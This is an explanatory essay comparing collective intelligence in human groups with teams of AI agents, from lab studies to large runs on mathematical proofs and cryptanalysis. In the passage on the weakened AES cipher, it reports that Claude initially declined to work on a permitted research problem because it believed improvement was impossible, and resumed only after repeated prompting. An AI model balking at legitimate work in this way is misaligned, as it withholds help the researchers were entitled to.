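In *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, Derex, Edmiston and colleagues (2024) compared people with the same total time. Their 570 participants combined materials into tools and used the tools to build virtual totem poles. Some worked in groups of two or four for 25 minutes. Others worked in chains of four, in which each person inherited the previous person's recipes. Some worked alone for 25 minutes on each of four days, keeping their own recipes from one day to the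 next.

The people who came back on four days scored much higher than the groups of four or the chains. However, people who worked alone for 50 minutes without a break did only about as well as pairs or the first two people in a chain. Their pace dropped in the second half, so part of the advantage of returning on another day came from rest.

Practice also mattered. By the fourth session, people using their own recipes took 3.2 minutes to rebuild their tools, while those who had inherited someone else's took 8.7 minutes to rebuild fewer tools. Groups also wasted effort duplicating work. The chance that no other member had already made a given combination was 45% in pairs and 34% in groups of four.

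This is the human equivalent of a matched-compute comparison, and the groups scored lower than the lone workers. Derex and colleagues doubt that the comparison is fair, because the lone workers had four times as much practice as anyone in a group, and nobody had told the groups to divide the work. The groups also finished in 25 minutes what took the lone workers four days, which could matter more than the lower score when a task is urgent.

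### Do groups have an intelligence of their own?

These experiments mostly treated differences between people as noise, whereas psychologists who study intelligence are interested in those differences. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) looked for the same pattern in groups. They gave 192 groups of two to five people tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming and planning a shopping trip.

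Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others. In the first study, of 40 groups, a single factor accounted for 43% of the variation in scores. Woolley and her co-authors called it collective intelligence, or *c*. The figure sounds larger than it is. If every pair among *k* tasks has the same correlation *r*, the share of the main factor is

(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*

Five unrelated tasks would therefore give a share of 20%. The average correlation in the study was 0.28, which gives 42%, close to the published figure. Twenty tasks with the same correlation would give 32%.

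The weak link between *c* and the members' intelligence drew the most attention. Over both studies, *c* had a correlation of 0.15 with the members' average score on an intelligence test, or about 2% of the variation, and 0.19 with the highest member's score. Groups with a higher *c* shared speaking turns more evenly, and their members were better at judging emotions from photographs of eyes. Group cohesion, motivation and satisfaction did not predict *c*.

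Judging emotions is an individual ability, however, so the study is not simply evidence that organisation matters more than the members' ability. Wu, Dale and Hawkins argue in *Group coordination catalyzes individual and cultural intelligence* that people can take on complementary roles because each can work out what the others want, know and are about to do. If they are right, good organisation depends heavily on this individual skill.

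Two later analyses reached very different conclusions. Bates and Gupta (2017) ran three studies with 106 groups and found, according to *High-performing teams* (Rowe, Hattie and Munro, 2024), that the members' average intelligence explained around 80% of the differences between groups. In *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*, Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021) pooled 22 studies with 1,356 groups and again found a single factor. The way a group collaborated predicted this factor best, followed by individual skill. Carnegie Mellon University, where Woolley works, described collaboration as "about twice as important".

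The larger sample doesn't settle the matter. Woolley was one of the authors, and Rowe and colleagues point out that her team ran all 22 studies using its own online set of tests. *g versus c*, a review of 19 samples by Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), found that every attempt by Woolley and her collaborators to reproduce the factor had succeeded, while every independent attempt had failed at least in part.

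### How the studies could disagree so much

The choice of tasks is one likely reason the results differ. Some of Bates and Gupta's group tasks closely resembled intelligence tests, such as filling in missing letters and completing patterns, which one bright member can solve for everyone. Woolley's groups also had to type a text together and negotiate over limited resources, where poor teamwork can do more harm. Each study's tasks therefore favoured the result it reported. Barlow and Dennis, working independently, found no single factor in online groups, but their set of tests was also weak, with only three tasks. *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?* reports that Woolley's team used eight tasks and found the factor both in face-to-face groups and in groups that communicated only by text.

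Small samples add a lot of uncertainty. In Woolley's first study, the correlation between *c* and average intelligence was 0.19, but with 40 groups the true value could plausibly be anywhere from −0.13 to 0.47. For all 192 groups, the correlation was 0.15, with a range of about 0.01 to 0.29. Three earlier reviews of research on group performance give an average correlation of 0.28 with members' intelligence, which is just inside that range. Rowe and colleagues calculate that around 80% of the studies in their own review were too small to reliably detect a correlation of this size.

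Imprecise tests also hide real links. If *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the reliabilities of two tests (1 for a test without random error), then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(*R*₁*R*₂)

With reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, an observed correlation of 0.15 would mean a true correlation of 0.22. The true correlation would have to be 0.89 to explain 80% of the variation. Measurement error can therefore account for only a small part of the gap between Woolley's result and that of Bates and Gupta.

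The two sides' figures, "80%" and "twice as important", depend on how much the groups studied differ in ability, so neither holds for groups in general. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the average scores of random groups of three have a standard deviation of only 8.7, because high and low scores partly cancel out. Suppose that ability and teamwork each explain half of the variation in performance between groups. If a researcher then recruits from one university and the spread in ability halves, ability's share drops to 20%, although the same increase in ability still improves a group's performance by the same amount.

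Tests of later performance don't settle which matters more. In the 2021 review, *c* correlated at 0.26 with group performance on a separate task, compared with 0.06 for average intelligence, but the second figure comes from only five samples. In the 2024 study of 29 groups of Australian students, two factors fitted the scores better than one, and both individual and collective measures predicted grades on group assignments, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.47. Members' intelligence probably matters more than Woolley's 2% suggests, and the way people work together adds something that intelligence tests miss, but the evidence isn't good enough to say how much.

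### When the members are nearly identical

Copies of one AI model are an extreme case of a group with little spread in ability. Differences in average ability between teams of such copies therefore explain almost none of the differences in their results, and the rest must come from organisation and luck. This would be true however much ability mattered, so neither this result nor Woolley's low correlations show that replacing every copy with a better model would change little.

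The remedy game is more informative, because it didn't depend on some players being cleverer than others. The pairs benefited from having tried different things, and copies could benefit in the same way. But isolation only preserves differences that arise in the first place. If each of three pairs has a chance *p* of taking the first path and otherwise takes the second, the chance that all three take the same one is

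*p*³ + (1 − *p*)³

With *p* at one half, the chance that all choose the same path is 25%, which happens to match the three groups out of twelve in which this occurred. If copies of a model chose the first path 95% of the time, the chance would be 86%. Even ten isolated teams would all choose the same path 60% of the time. A developer who knew about both paths could assign them, but the students didn't know there were two.

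Duplicated work could also be a bigger problem for copies. In the totem game, about two-thirds of the combinations that people in groups of four tried had also been made by another member, even though the members had different habits. Copies with the same instructions would probably repeat each other more often. But copies would be easier to direct than the students, whom nobody had asked to search in different places.

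## Controlled tests: one AI agent against a team

Researchers can control AI agents far more tightly than they can control students in a laboratory. They can build a team from copies of the same model, give each copy the same tools and instructions, and count every token it uses. Results still differ on whether teams help, largely because studies compare teams against different baselines.

### A hundred attempts at one problem

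The cheapest alternative to a team is independent sampling. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *N* independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

With *p* at 1% and 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. A team of 100 agents that solves half of such problems would therefore have done better with its members working independently, even though it far outperforms a single agent's 1%.

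The 63% assumes that attempts fail independently. Suppose instead that the 1% is an average over different problems, and that the model succeeds 10% of the time on one problem in ten but never on the rest, because every copy has the same misconception. A hundred attempts at each problem will then solve nearly all of the problems it can solve, or about 10% of the total. If the model always solves one problem in a hundred and never solves the others, the figure stays at 1% however many copies run.

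The 63% also assumes that something can recognise the right answer. A computer can check a formal proof, and programmers can often run tests on code. Without any check, a person who picks one of the hundred answers at random is right 1% of the time, and a vote fails if one particular mistake is more common than the truth. Many checks are imperfect. If a checker passes every right answer but also a share *f* of the wrong ones, an answer picked from those that pass is right with probability

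*p* / (*p* + *f*(1 − *p*))

With *f* at 5%, this is about 17%, and running more copies doesn't raise it. A team can therefore beat independent sampling by making its attempts less alike or by getting better at telling good answers from bad ones.

### One agent and four kinds of team

Kim and colleagues tested 260 combinations of model, task and organisation. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team, mostly of three or four agents. Members of independent teams work alone, and a program joins their results. Centralised teams have a lead agent, decentralised teams debate, and hybrid teams combine a lead agent with direct messages between members. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The strongest were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are all more than a year old.

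The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved.

| Task | One agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35 | 55 | 63 |
| Web research | 32 | 21 | 32 |
| Office work | 63 | 56 | 62 |
| Fixing software | 52 | 44 | 51 |
| Command-line jobs | 34 | 35 | 28 |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57 | 17 | 28 |

The effect of using a team depended heavily on the task. Centralised teams did 80.8% better than the single agent in financial analysis, while independent teams did 70.0% worse in planning. On average, using a team made little difference. Over all six tasks, decentralised teams solved 47.7% and single agents 46.6%, and the other types of team solved slightly or much less.

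The agents' logs contain a possible explanation. When a team analysed a company, one agent could read regulatory news while another went through official filings and a third looked at operations. A single agent did these one after another and didn't get far with any of them. In the Minecraft task, a single agent making a stone wall looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, which all the agents could already see, so only the third agent did anything necessary.

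The weak results of independent teams are consistent with the 63% in the earlier calculation. That calculation assumes a checker that picks out the right answer, which is the most valuable part of independent sampling. The program in these teams only joined the members' outputs, without a vote or a comparison.

Kim and colleagues estimated from the logs how much extra work errors caused as they passed through a team. Relative to a single agent, the figure was 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralised ones and 4.4 for centralised ones, where the lead agent compares results before using them. These figures measure extra work, not how often teams failed. Independent teams failed on 63% of tasks, about 1.2 times the 53% rate for single agents.

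Having a lead agent also made teams less likely to overlook facts they had established earlier, an error that a single agent should be good at avoiding. Single agents made this error in 16% to 25% of cases, compared with 8% for centralised teams. Tran and Kiela's theorem assumes that agents use context perfectly, which these single agents evidently did not.

### When one agent is already good

Kim and colleagues also found that teams help less when a single agent already does well. In the statistical model they fitted to their results, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

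0.040 − 0.236 *P*

where *P* is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average. The effect reaches zero when *P* is 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. Above that, more agents tend to make things worse. On the software and command-line tasks, this rule correctly predicted whether a team would help in 15 of 16 cases.

The exact threshold is uncertain. The first number, 0.040, could plausibly be anywhere from −0.074 to 0.155, which would move the threshold well down or up. The 260 results also come from only six benchmarks, and after accounting for this, Kim and colleagues treat the declining benefit as a tendency rather than a confirmed effect. There are exceptions in both directions. OpenAI's models solved 46.5% of the financial tasks alone but 79% in centralised teams, while web research and command-line jobs were below the threshold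 yet gained little or nothing.

The study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026). The title suggests that teams will matter less as models improve. This is plausible for any given task, partly because an agent that already solves 90% of a benchmark can improve by at most 11%. But the threshold applies to the score on a particular task, and better models are also given harder tasks, where their scores start low again. Whether teams help there depends on whether the work can be divided, as the financial analysis could and the crafting couldn't. The published abstract accordingly calls the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle".

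It is unclear how well the study matched compute. According to the paper, every system had the same budget, averaging 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt, but teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent. If teams did use more tokens, some of the gain in financial analysis came from extra computing, and the losses in planning are worse than they look. If they didn't, each member of a team of four had about 1,200 tokens, or less than two pages of text, in which to think and write to the others. That is a severe test of teamwork, and companies that run large teams of agents use far more tokens.

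### A shared store that agents can search

In *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2026) blame the poor results of large teams on how much each agent has to read. When every agent receives every other agent's output, adding agents fills up everyone's context. If all the results go to a lead agent, its context fills up too. Their system, ScaleMAS, has no lead agent, no roles and no direct messages. Agents publish short findings in a shared store, search it and look up particular entries. A search returns at most eight findings, whether four or a hundred agents are writing to the store.

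With so few results per search, the ranking has to be good. ScaleMAS ranks findings by how well they match the search terms and by a weight *s*, which starts at zero. Each time another finding cites this one, the weight changes to

*s* + 0.3(1 − *s*)

so three citations in quick succession bring it to 0.66. It also falls by 2% at every step, so findings that nobody uses any more sink down the list. Citations turned out to be a good guide to quality. In a web research test, findings that named a document containing key evidence got about twice as many citations from other agents as findings that named other documents.

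With a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, going from one agent to sixteen raised the score from 38% to 65% on web research and from 24% to 56% on theorem proving. In a third test, agents looked for twenty contradictions that the researchers had planted in software manuals. One agent found 4%, sixteen found 29%, and 128 found 51%. The theorem-proving score levelled off just below 60%, with most of the improvement coming from the first sixteen agents, so the evidence that 128 agents are better than sixteen comes mainly from the contradiction test. That test doesn't penalise false alarms, so an agent that reported every passage would in principle get full marks.

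Part of the improvement came from running more agents, and part had nothing to do with teamwork. To separate these causes, Qi, Zhao and colleagues ran teams of four in which each agent could read only its own entries in the store, and teams of four with no store.

| Four agents with | Web research | Proofs | Fixing software | Contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared store | 55.1 | 42.0 | 80.0 | 10.0 |
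| Private stores | 46.8 | 38.0 | 71.6 | 6.6 |
| No store | 38.0 | 36.0 | 68.0 | 8.1 |

On web research, letting agents read each other's findings added 8.3 points, and letting them keep private notes added 8.8. One agent with private notes did as well as four without them. Good notes help an agent even when it works alone, so comparing ScaleMAS with plain agents would make teamwork's contribution look about twice as large as it was.

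The notes may have been so useful because the agents had poor memories. In every test except the one on fixing software, whenever an agent's history reached ten turns, the system replaced all but the last three turns with a summary of at most 1,024 tokens. A single agent took about 300 turns on a web research question, so it must have lost many details. But the agents that fixed software kept their full history and still gained 8.4 points from reading each other's work.

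Compute was matched more convincingly here than in the study by Kim and colleagues, at least between teams. With Claude 5 Sonnet and about 3.5 million tokens per web research question, eight agents that shared findings answered 79.8% of questions correctly, while four that worked separately answered 72.0%. Sharing let the larger group do more with the same tokens because its agents repeated less of each other's reading. Eight agents using the smaller model took only 5.4 times as many turns in total as one agent.

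Nobody gave a single agent the whole team's budget, so the results don't show whether eight agents are better than one that works eight times as long. In every test except the one with planted contradictions, a group got credit if any member was right. That scoring is fair for comparing groups of the same size, and a computer can identify a correct proof, but someone with a research question would still have to choose among eight answers.

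The way the store ranked findings also mattered a lot. When Qi, Zhao and colleagues ranked them by search terms and citations, eight agents answered 60.0% of the web research questions. With search terms alone, eight agents answered 40.8%, which was less than four agents managed with only their own notes. Similarly, extra examples didn't help the students who built paper planes when they couldn't concentrate on the best one.

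### Is eight the right number of agents?

Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) are more pessimistic about large teams in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*. The title refers to Fred Brooks's book on software projects, known for warning that adding people to a late project makes it later. Wu, Liang and Hu had between one and 32 agents build web applications, such as a shop or a library catalogue, and measured the average number of tokens used per agent. This average was lowest at about eight agents and rose in larger teams, which they attribute to coordination overhead. The number of possible pairs grows from 28 with eight agents to 496 with 32, so unrestricted communication could use many more tokens.

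The scaling test suggests that agents with fixed roles and no good way to limit what they read become more expensive as their number grows, which is the problem ScaleMAS was meant to solve. It doesn't show that eight is the best team size, because it measured tokens and not the quality of the applications, and total tokens rose with every increase in team size. Low token use per agent may mean that the members worked efficiently or that some had little to do. Customers would want to know what an application of a given quality costs, which the test didn't measure.

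### Auctions between weak agents

*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses a market to choose which agent acts. Each agent has a bid, some virtual money, and instructions for when to step in and what to do. Of the agents willing to act, the highest bidder takes the next step and pays its bid to the agent that acted before it. The agent that finishes the task collects the reward.

Suppose a planner, a solver and a checker bid 1, 2 and 3, and a correct answer earns 5. The planner pays 1 to the system and receives 2 from the solver. The solver receives 3 from the checker, and the checker collects 5, so all three make a profit. If the answer is wrong, the checker loses 3. A checker that keeps building on bad work goes bankrupt and stops paying the solver. Money therefore reaches the early steps that lead to success, although nobody judges those steps directly. Between tasks, the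 system removes bankrupt agents and makes altered copies of rich ones.

The best-known result is on maths problems, where agents built on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, improved from 15.9% to 57.0% after practice in the market. The same model working alone scored 51.9%. John (2026) gives these figures in *Building an Economy of AI Minds*, an article from Harvard's Kempner Institute, but doesn't mention that 57.0% was the best of several runs. The average was 43.9%, which is below the single agent's score. The 51.9% is also a previously published score, so the conditions may have been different. The agents' starting score was low largely because each could write only about 128 tokens at a time. Practice mostly recovered the performance lost to this limit, and on average it didn't recover all of it.

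In a test on financial research, the market beat a single agent even on average, scoring 52.5% against 45.0%. Qi, Su and colleagues also ran this test with parts of the system removed. The average fell to 48.0% without the auction, 33.5% without copies of successful agents, and 26.0% without new agents to replace the failures. The auction therefore contributed much less than the trial and error that improved the agents' instructions. In principle, a developer could improve a single agent's instructions in the same way. A rival system whose agents share experience as they evolve scored 50.0%.

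The market also designed slightly better chip configurations than a single agent with the same model, cutting a combined measure of energy and delay by about 9%. None of these tests settles whether a market is a better use of computing power. According to John, the team still plans to compare the market with a stronger model and with a single model that thinks for longer, all on equal budgets.

A later system suggests how far organisation can make up for weaker agents. In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026), cheap Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents bid for steps in a simulated news research task. Together they closed 82% of the accuracy gap between one such agent and the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about a tenth of Pro's cost. In Henrich's model of toolmaking, a larger population could likewise make up for less able learners. But Gemini 3.1 Pro was still more accurate than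 the team, and a team of strong agents might do better than either.

### Training copies to work together

Developers usually train models individually and then put them in teams, where they can work poorly together. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two models working together did worse than one. In *s3*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train small models as a team. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, and rewarded behaviour becomes more likely.

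Four copies of a model work at the same time, and each decides when to send a message and when to read one. No copy has a role. All four get the same reward,

*R* = *S*(1 − 0.25 *u*)

where *S* is 1 if any copy finds the answer and 0 otherwise, and *u* is the share of the team's token allowance that it used. A team that succeeds with half its allowance earns 0.875. The training compares eight attempts by separate teams at the same problem and reinforces whatever the better teams did, including their messages.

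Jha and colleagues tried two tasks. In one, each agent knows a single number, and at least one agent has to collect all of them and put them in order. This gets harder as the team grows. If each transfer of a number works with probability *q*, a given agent in a team of *N* ends up with the complete list with probability

*q*^(*N* − 1)

If each transfer works 90% of the time (*q* = 90%), this is 73% for four agents but 21% for sixteen. Keeping it at 73% for sixteen agents would require transfers that work 98% of the time. When the team doubled from four agents to eight, the trained copies solved over 25 times as many of these problems as the strongest baseline. That shows the copies had learned to exchange information reliably, but not that a team is better than one agent, because one agent that knew all the numbers could sort them itself.

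The other task is a fairer contest because any agent could complete it alone. Agents search for the exit in a maze with three doors at every junction. All copies see the doors in the same order, so those with the same habits tend to explore the same dead ends. The trained teams repeated nearly 50% less of each other's work and beat independent copies by up to 9.4 percentage points.

Jha and colleagues also trained the independent copies for the task, with the same number of attempts and the same token allowance for each agent, so the gain came from learning to cooperate and not from extra practice or computing. This is the cleanest evidence here that coordination can improve without a larger model. But the models were very small, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, and a maze has an exit that an agent recognises on arrival. Larger models may already know how to divide up a search, or may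 have more to gain from learning it.

Cooperation broke down when each copy earned a reward only for its own success. Sending a message uses the sender's tokens and helps another copy, so the sender had no incentive to do it. Copies with identical weights evidently don't share what they find unless they have a reason to, which developers can provide by rewarding the whole team.

### Debates inside one model

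A single model can also produce something like a discussion. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) studied the text that models write before they answer. They gave 8,262 problems to two models trained to reason with reinforcement learning, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to similar models without that training. They then used another model to detect signs of conversation in the text, such as questions followed by answers, changes of perspective and disagreements that end in agreement.

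In reasoning of equal length, DeepSeek-R1 was 35 percentage points more likely than its sibling DeepSeek-V3 to include questions and answers, and 21 points more likely to include a change of perspective. On a chemistry problem, DeepSeek-R1 objected to its own assumption about which molecule was involved, while DeepSeek-V3 continued without raising any objection and got the answer wrong. Such exchanges were more common on harder problems.

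Kim, Lai and colleagues also ran experiments that help show whether writing this way improves reasoning or good reasoners just happen to do it. In a smaller model, they strengthened an internal feature associated with expressing surprise in conversation, and accuracy rose. They also trained small models with rewards only for correct answers in the right format, and the models still began to question themselves. Models first trained on dialogues improved faster than models first trained on monologues. The advantage was greatest early in training, so dialogue may be more a useful starting point than a requirement.

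Kim, Lai and colleagues see a parallel to collective intelligence in human groups. Their results support the claim that contrasting views improve reasoning, but they also give some reason to doubt that AI needs many agents. All the voices come from one model in one context, so each has access to everything the others wrote, not just a summary in a message. Developers get this kind of debate by rewarding right answers, without organising a team. The conversational style may also matter less than what comes with it, since a model that writes "wait" and checks a step may be doing what any careful person does alone.

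In the debates that Bertalanič and Fortuna tested, agents also gained far more from rereading their own answers than from seeing those of others. So one model can probably do much of what a group does when it debates a question that fits in a single context. But the voices that one model simulates have to take turns, while eight agents can read eight documents at once. The simulated voices also can't report on a document that the model hasn't opened. In ScaleMAS's web research test, the share of correct answers that relied on a key document opened only by another agent rose from 9% with two agents to 24% with eight.

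## Large and long-running teams of AI agents

Qi, Zhao and colleagues tested teams of up to 128 agents, and most other experiments have used far fewer. Companies have put a thousand or more agents to work on a single problem for a day or longer. These runs have produced some of AI's most impressive results, but nobody set them up as experiments, so it is hard to tell how much the teamwork contributed.

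### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. For about ninety years, mathematicians wondered whether smooth flow in these equations always stays smooth or can develop a singularity, where the fluid's speed grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute named the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that a team of AI agents answered the question in September by finding that a fluid at rest can develop a singularity under a smooth outside force.

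The official problem has four versions, A to D. Proving A or B would show that the fluid stays smooth, while proving C or D would show that it can break down. OpenAI gave A and B to some groups of agents and C and D to others. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their own group. Other groups tried the remaining Millennium problems and some easier questions.

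One of the easier questions was whether singularities can form in the Euler equations, which describe fluids without internal friction (viscosity). Nearly 100 agents proved in about 50 hours that singularities can form, which surprised OpenAI's researchers. The researchers then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They encouraged different groups to try different approaches. Later, they used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them on.

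The group that found the proof had received this kind of guidance and had about 10,000 agents running at once. It finished 88 hours after the first agents started. The model GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

OpenAI's procedure resembles the partly connected groups in Derex and Boyd's remedy game. But OpenAI published no comparison with fully connected groups, so the procedure's success doesn't show that keeping the groups apart was better than letting all the agents talk to each other from the start.

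### What did the team add?

The agents working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, or one message for every 48,000 tokens. Unless the messages were very long, most of what the agents wrote was their own work rather than communication. With 10,000 agents, each wrote about 13 million tokens on average, so an agent with a million-token context window couldn't have fit even its own output in context at once.

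Getting through this much computing in a week required many agents, whether or not their messages helped. Even if the 10,000 agents worked only in the last 38 hours, after the Euler result, one agent writing at the same pace would have needed more than 40 years to do the same amount of work.

A more practical control would be to run 10,000 agents independently with the same number of tokens, since Lean could identify a correct proof among their attempts. OpenAI did not publish such a test or any results for a single agent or a smaller team on the same problem.

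The model was also new. OpenAI had started training it only on 28 August and reports that its benchmark performance was unprecedented. During the run, OpenAI replaced it with a further-trained version. Any of these changes, or the Euler solution, may have mattered more than the number of agents.

The agents also built on decades of human mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the approach to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid. They had found a way to combine an infinite series of smooth solutions, or "layers", into one with a singularity. But their method required an outside force that wasn't smooth, so it didn't meet the conditions of the prize. The remaining step was to keep the force smooth.

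A much smaller team, mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, was also working with several AI models. By 22 August they had a computer-checked proof of a singularity in the Euler equations with an outside force, and they say they also have an unverified proof for a somewhat easier version of Navier–Stokes. They made substantial progress without 10,000 agents, though Buckmaster says it was slow for most of the past year.

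A rumour about their work prompted OpenAI's attempt, and Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI adopted the pair's method. Scientific American reports that Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, denied this. Bubeck said the Euler proof used a totally different method, but OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before its release, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

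Bubeck estimates that the computing cost several million dollars. OpenAI's agents wrote 300 billion tokens, 170 billion of them on problems other than Navier–Stokes, and the Euler result is the only solution OpenAI reports from that work. The other Millennium problems didn't get a full trial, since OpenAI moved agents off them partway through. But the run gives no reason to think that a large enough team can solve every problem.

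### Fermat's Last Theorem, twice

Anthropic has published two runs on the same theorem, which makes it easier to compare ways of organising a team. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy

*a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ

when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, in 129 pages. Anthropic's agents had to formalise it, which means writing it in Lean with every step that a human reader would fill in.

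The agents' first attempts failed. Anthropic reports that they had some early success but soon lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) adds that they duplicated each other's work. The agents succeeded after switching to Prove2Me, a platform built at Columbia University for this kind of project.

Prove2Me keeps a graph that links each statement to the smaller statements it depends on. An agent can split a statement into parts or ask which unproved statements are ready to work on. The platform keeps statements and proofs in separate files, so agents can work at the same time without editing the same text. It also stores an ordinary-language description of each statement, which helps agents find results to reuse.

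With this platform, dozens of agents completed the proof in 11 days in August 2026. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the run, describes how the agents corrected each other. Agents usually checked that a statement was true before others worked on it, which caught several false statements early. On the third day, one agent dropped its planned proof after another pointed out a mistake in its reasoning. Tianyi Peng, who designed the Columbia platform and now works at Anthropic, occasionally suggested priorities, but the only mathematics people wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem.

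The change from failure to success is good evidence that organisation can determine what a team achieves. Anthropic did not say whether the failed attempts used the same model and as many tokens, which makes the evidence weaker.

In November, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) described a second run without Prove2Me or a researcher to steer it. The table compares the two runs.

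| | August run | November run |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Model | Similar to Claude Fable 5.1 | Early version of Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Coordination | Prove2Me, occasional human direction | Shared database, one lead agent |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | About 1.9 million |

The November team started with more than the August team had, so its better model may not fully explain why it didn't need the special platform. Martin and colleagues gave it a list of 60 statements to prove, made up of the theorem and 59 milestones on the way to it. They also supplied the definitions these statements use, a one-sentence sketch of the proof, and 47 lemmas, or intermediate results, that the August team had already proved.

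Forty-seven is far fewer than the 29,500 theorems in the August proof, but some lemmas are far harder than others. On the fourth day of that run, an agent checked a lemma that another agent expected to take days and found that its proof relied on a theorem expected to take months. The list of milestones also broke the theorem into smaller pieces, which is part of Prove2Me's job.

The November team still needed a lot of coordination. One lead agent assigned work to 999 helpers. They used the database to claim tasks, share notes and record finished work. The database could handle a thousand agents writing at once. Each agent also had its own virtual machine. When agents had shared a single machine, more than half of the runs with 100 agents had to stop or restart because memory, disk space or processing power ran out.

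The main change is that the agents organised more of the work themselves. Martin and colleagues assigned the roles of lead and helper and provided general tools, but gave no other instructions on how to organise the work. Epoch AI expected this shift. Running both models with both sets of tools from the same starting point would test how much of the change came from the better model.

The second run was only about nine times as fast as the first. If "dozens" means fifty, the November team had twenty times as many agents and a third as much text to write. With no delays and the same writing speed per agent, it should have finished about sixty times as fast. Agents may have spent much of their time waiting for the lead, for each other's results or for Lean to check a proof.

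### A few agents and one researcher

Some important results have come from much smaller teams. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method of proving who sent a message. It was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found a much faster attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000.

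HAWK's security depends on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that an efficient method for finding a certain symmetry in the lattice would permit an attack, but they hadn't shown whether such a method could be found. Claude found one that, for the smallest version of HAWK, reduced the expected computation needed to recover a key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The researcher wasn't an expert on lattices and mostly gave advice on managing the project, such as how to keep track of ideas.

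Several agents worked on the attack, so it may not show what one capable agent can do alone. Two of them investigated the key idea. One rejected it as infeasible, and the other found a way to make it work. They exchanged messages until they agreed that the attack was effective. Two copies of a model can therefore disagree usefully. A single agent might have given up on the idea, although it might also have caught its own mistake on a second look, as the agents in Bertalanič and Fortuna's tests often did.

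A related project shows how copies of a model can also share a mistake. Anthropic asked Claude to improve the best attack on a weakened version of AES, a cipher that protects much of the world's data. At first Claude wouldn't work on the problem because it believed improvement was impossible. A researcher replied that models tend to think this and need a good amount of prompting. Claude then rewrote its agents' instructions so that they would look for new ideas. After several more days and a few more prompts, it had an attack at least 200 times faster than the previous best. More copies with the original belief would probably have given up too.

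It is unclear how many agents worked on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude in November 2026. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of a function closely connected to the prime numbers. An earlier attempt failed to prove it but, according to Anthropic, raised the share of zeros known to satisfy it from 41.6% to 67.2%. The technology site TechSpot reports that this attempt used 60 instances of Claude and that 650 ideas failed.

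Anthropic's record of the session describes a coordinator that ran for 54 hours and did almost no mathematics itself. It gave each of the other agents a written brief and a list of earlier reports to read first, and required them to test their arguments on a similar function for which the Riemann hypothesis is false. An argument that works equally well for that function must contain a mistake, so the agents could quickly find bad ideas before others built on them.

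These cases can't be used to measure how results improve with the number of agents, because the problems, models and budgets all differ. Companies also have more reason to publish successes than failures. But the HAWK attack shows that a difficult, original result doesn't always need thousands of agents.

### Writing everything down and reading little of it

A team that works for days has to store what it learns outside its agents' context windows. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents that wrote a 100,000-line program over nearly 2,000 sessions, or about 125 per agent. The shared code preserved their work between sessions. Human populations also preserve techniques for longer than any member lives, but only if people learn them from others.

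The AI Village is a long-running test of whether agents do the same. AI Digest, a group that tracks what AI can do, gives agents from several companies a shared goal, their own computers, a group chat, email and documents. The Village began with four agents working two hours a day and now has 27 working eight. Kozobarich reports on it as an outside observer in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*.

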